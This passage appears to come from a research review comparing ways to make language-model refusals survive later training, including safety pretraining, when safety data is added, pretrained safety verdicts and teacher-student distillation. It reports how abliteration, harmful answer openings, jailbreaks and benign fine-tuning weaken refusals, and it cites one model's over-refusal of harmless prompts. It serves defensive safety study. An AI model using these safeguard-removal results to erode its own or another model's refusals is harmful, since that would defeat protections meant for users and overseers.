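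There is little evidence on depth. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment to the base model, which suggests that the training hides some old behaviour without replacing it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work in which many poorly aligned reasoning models recognised harmful prompts and kept a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning, then lost it just before answering. If this also happens after deliberative alignment, the weak point may have moved from the start of the answer to the end of the reasoning. None of the training methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared, including SFT with reasoning, made refusal both well distributed and easy to correct without reducing general ability.

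### Safety text in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added safety data to pretraining, the largest stage of training. They scored web text for harm, rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the risks, and turned the most harmful passages into refusal dialogues and moral lessons. They then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this text.

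After pretraining, all the models learned from a similar mixture of helpful and safety examples, and attacks on them almost never succeeded. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. The table gives the attack success rate after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6 |
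| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral lessons as well | 20.0 |

Filtering out harmful text made refusals slightly less durable, so the benefit came from the text the researchers put in its place. Maini and colleagues say the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but these lowered the rate by only 5.1 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. Each step also added more safety text, so the results can't fully separate the effect of its content from that of its amount.

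The researchers also inserted a special tag at random places in harmful pretraining text. As the model writes an answer, a search method called SafeBeam can use the tag's predicted probability to discard continuations that look harmful. After the mathematics fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the model had learned the tag in pretraining, and about 30% when it had learned it only in instruction fine-tuning.

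The comparison probably changed more than timing, so the 22-point difference may overstate timing's effect. The 8% figure matches the result for the full method, which includes the rewritten text, refusals, moral lessons and SafeBeam, while the model with the later tag had standard pretraining. The added text had already lowered the rate to 20.0% without any tags, so early tagging may account for at most about 12 of the 22 points, and SafeBeam may account for some of those.

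In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that the finished model, SafeLM, often gave harmful answers when they supplied the opening of the answer. Its refusals could therefore survive mathematics training without having much token depth. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) removed an estimated refusal direction from the study's models. The models pretrained on several kinds of safety data together kept their refusals best, although the test had only 50 harmful prompts.

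### Moving the same text earlier or later

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used Maini and colleagues' data but varied when they introduced the safety data: at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. Their models began with only the safest text.

After mathematics fine-tuning, refusals were most robust with ordinary text generation when safety training had started 20% of the way through pretraining, and with SafeBeam when it had started at the beginning. An earlier start also gave the model more safety text, but if only the amount mattered, starting at the beginning should have been best in both cases. Sam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that very early safety training may teach crude rules before the model has learned enough about language and the world.

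*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) controlled the timing more closely. It split a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model into six branches after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. Each branch was trained on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety material. The safety material contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six branches then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, followed by the same DPO on general preferences.

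After SFT, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. DPO then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web branch but only 24.0 in the safety branch. RL on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap (16.9 versus 6.1 points), even though both branches learned the task equally well. Two models can therefore refuse equally often and still differ in how easily later training weakens their refusals.

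In another comparison, two models were pretrained on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, DPO lowered refusal by about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. The smaller drop with late safety text is hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier safety training is always deeper.

The protection shrank as the added text became a smaller share of pretraining. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens made up about 1% of the total, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. If the effect depends on this share, a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 was, would need about 59 billion tokens of added text to match the 1% result. The safety branch also refused more harmless prompts, and a harm classifier rated the two branches' answers as similarly harmful. Some of the protection that survived may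 therefore have been a general tendency to refuse.

### Values and refusals behave differently

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model values as well as refusals. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for the model to follow, and used another model to add short first-person reflections on those principles to about 10% of the pretraining documents. After pretraining 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, they trained them on conversations in a similar voice, 90% general and 10% about safety.

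One version trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and a second trained on them only near the end. Both learned to predict exactly the same text, so the comparison separates the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of safety data. The first version followed the constitution more closely and did 19 percentage points better at avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas that neither version had trained on. The second resisted jailbreaks better.

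The researchers then trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. When the researchers added 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data, the rate was about 2% for every method, including ordinary pretraining. Even without those examples, the early models kept their lead on following the constitution and on the dilemmas.

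Removing the refusal direction also broke refusals in every model. The models pretrained with reflections lost the most, but they kept their advantage in following the constitution. Early training therefore seems to have made some value judgements more durable without doing the same for refusal. However, the researchers measured those judgements from the probabilities of fixed choices and refusals from written answers, so the type of test could explain part of the difference.

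This result is less encouraging than Maini and colleagues', but the two studies used different safety text and different later training. Maini and colleagues saw no loss of helpfulness on harmless prompts that sounded harmful, while Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of the harmless prompts in their tests. When they replaced SafeLM's post-training with their own, over-refusal fell to 17.3% and attacks succeeded more often, so much of its caution must have come from its original post-training.

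### Checking the answer as it grows

Li, Tang and colleagues used pretraining to address token depth more directly. They inserted a verdict of safe or unsafe after each passage of roughly 100 words. An unsafe verdict ended the text, so the model learned to stop there. SFT used the same format, which gave the finished model repeated chances to stop while writing an answer.

One experiment tested the idea in an artificial world where a model may explain what a drug does but must not say which drug would cause a particular injury. Removing every forbidden statement from the pretraining text wasn't enough, because the model could infer the forbidden answers from the permitted ones. After harmless fine-tuning, it gave forbidden answers 43.2% of the time, compared with 2.2% when its training included safety verdicts.

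For ordinary language, the researchers compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned the verdicts in both pretraining and SFT with one that learned them only in SFT. The first recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the second, and it was more robust when the researchers supplied a harmful opening. This is better evidence about token depth than the fine-tuning tests. But the first model had much more training on verdicts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning them early.

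Both versions stayed robust after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, and they differed clearly only after training on harmful examples. Even the robustness after harmless fine-tuning depended on two measures under the model provider's control: adding about 30 original training examples to the new data and starting each answer with a prompt for a verdict. Without these measures, harmless fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of the version with pretrained verdicts from zero to 20.8%.

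### Passing the robustness on after pretraining

If safety has to come early to last, a model with ordinary pretraining shouldn't be able to acquire the same durability afterwards. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to transfer it from SafeLM to an ordinary SmolLM2 model of the same size. The ordinary model, or student, wrote its own continuations of safety text, and SafeLM, the teacher, supplied target probabilities for each token. The loss was

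$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_{\text{student}}}\left[\sum_l D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l\,\|\,q_l)\right]$$

where *p*<sub>*l*</sub> and *q*<sub>*l*</sub> are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token at position *l*. The teacher can therefore correct the student wherever its own writing becomes unsafe. For comparison, the researchers trained one student on text that SafeLM had written and another with a teacher that had learned safety only after pretraining. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, in per cent.

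| Training of the ordinary model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary teacher, student's text | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| SafeLM as teacher, SafeLM's text | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| SafeLM as teacher, student's text | 0.2 | 5.2 |

SafeLM's own rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the student acquired much, but not all, of its durability. More safety prompts alone weren't enough, because the other two taught models used the same prompts and did no better than ordinary safety training. The successful method resembles training on recovery examples, since both give a model practice from points where its own answer could go wrong. The student didn't need safety text during its own pretraining, but the method depended on a teacher that had learned safety early, so it doesn't show that early exposure is unnecessary altogether.

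The student also kept its general ability. It scored 48.4% on MMLU, while SafeLM scored 26.6%, barely better than guessing. Safety text probably isn't the main reason for SafeLM's low score. On school mathematics, SafeLM scored 5.3%, Sam and colleagues' model trained only on the safest text scored 4.9%, and their model trained with safety data from the start scored 7.4%.

### Separation, amount or timing

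Safety behaviour could be more durable after safety pretraining because safety is trained separately from helpfulness, because the model sees more safety text, or because it sees that text earlier. The table shows what the main comparisons changed.

| Comparison | Amount of safety text | Timing | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, added types of text | Changed | Same | Similar |
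| Maini and colleagues, early or late tags | Probably changed | Changed | Similar |
| Sam and colleagues, starting points | Changed | Changed | Same |
| *Similar Models Learn Differently*, reversed order | Same | Changed | Same |
| Minder and colleagues, early or late reflections | Same | Changed | Same |
| Li, Tang and colleagues, verdicts with or without pretraining | Changed | Changed | Same |

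Only two comparisons changed the timing of the text without changing the amount, and in both, later text protected refusals better. The later text still came before SFT, so these studies don't test whether it would work as well afterward. They do count against the simple view that starting safety training earlier makes refusals deeper.

The amount of safety data seems to matter mostly at low levels. When Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%, resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply once any were included, but only modestly beyond 5%. The content matters too. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a model branch trained on general discussion of norms and AI behaviour gained no consistent protection, even though that text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety material.

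None of these pretraining studies tested the effect of training helpfulness and refusal separately. All the models, including those whose refusals later proved durable, learned both from one mixture in SFT. Shang and colleagues' most durable student also trained for both goals at once, with 70% of the weight on the teacher's corrections and 30% on a mixture of general and safety conversations. Joint training therefore doesn't always produce fragile refusals. To test the effect of separation, an experimenter could give two copies of a model the same safety and general text late in pretraining, mixed for one copy and in alternating blocks for the other. Both copies would then get the same amount of each kind of text, with the same average timing.
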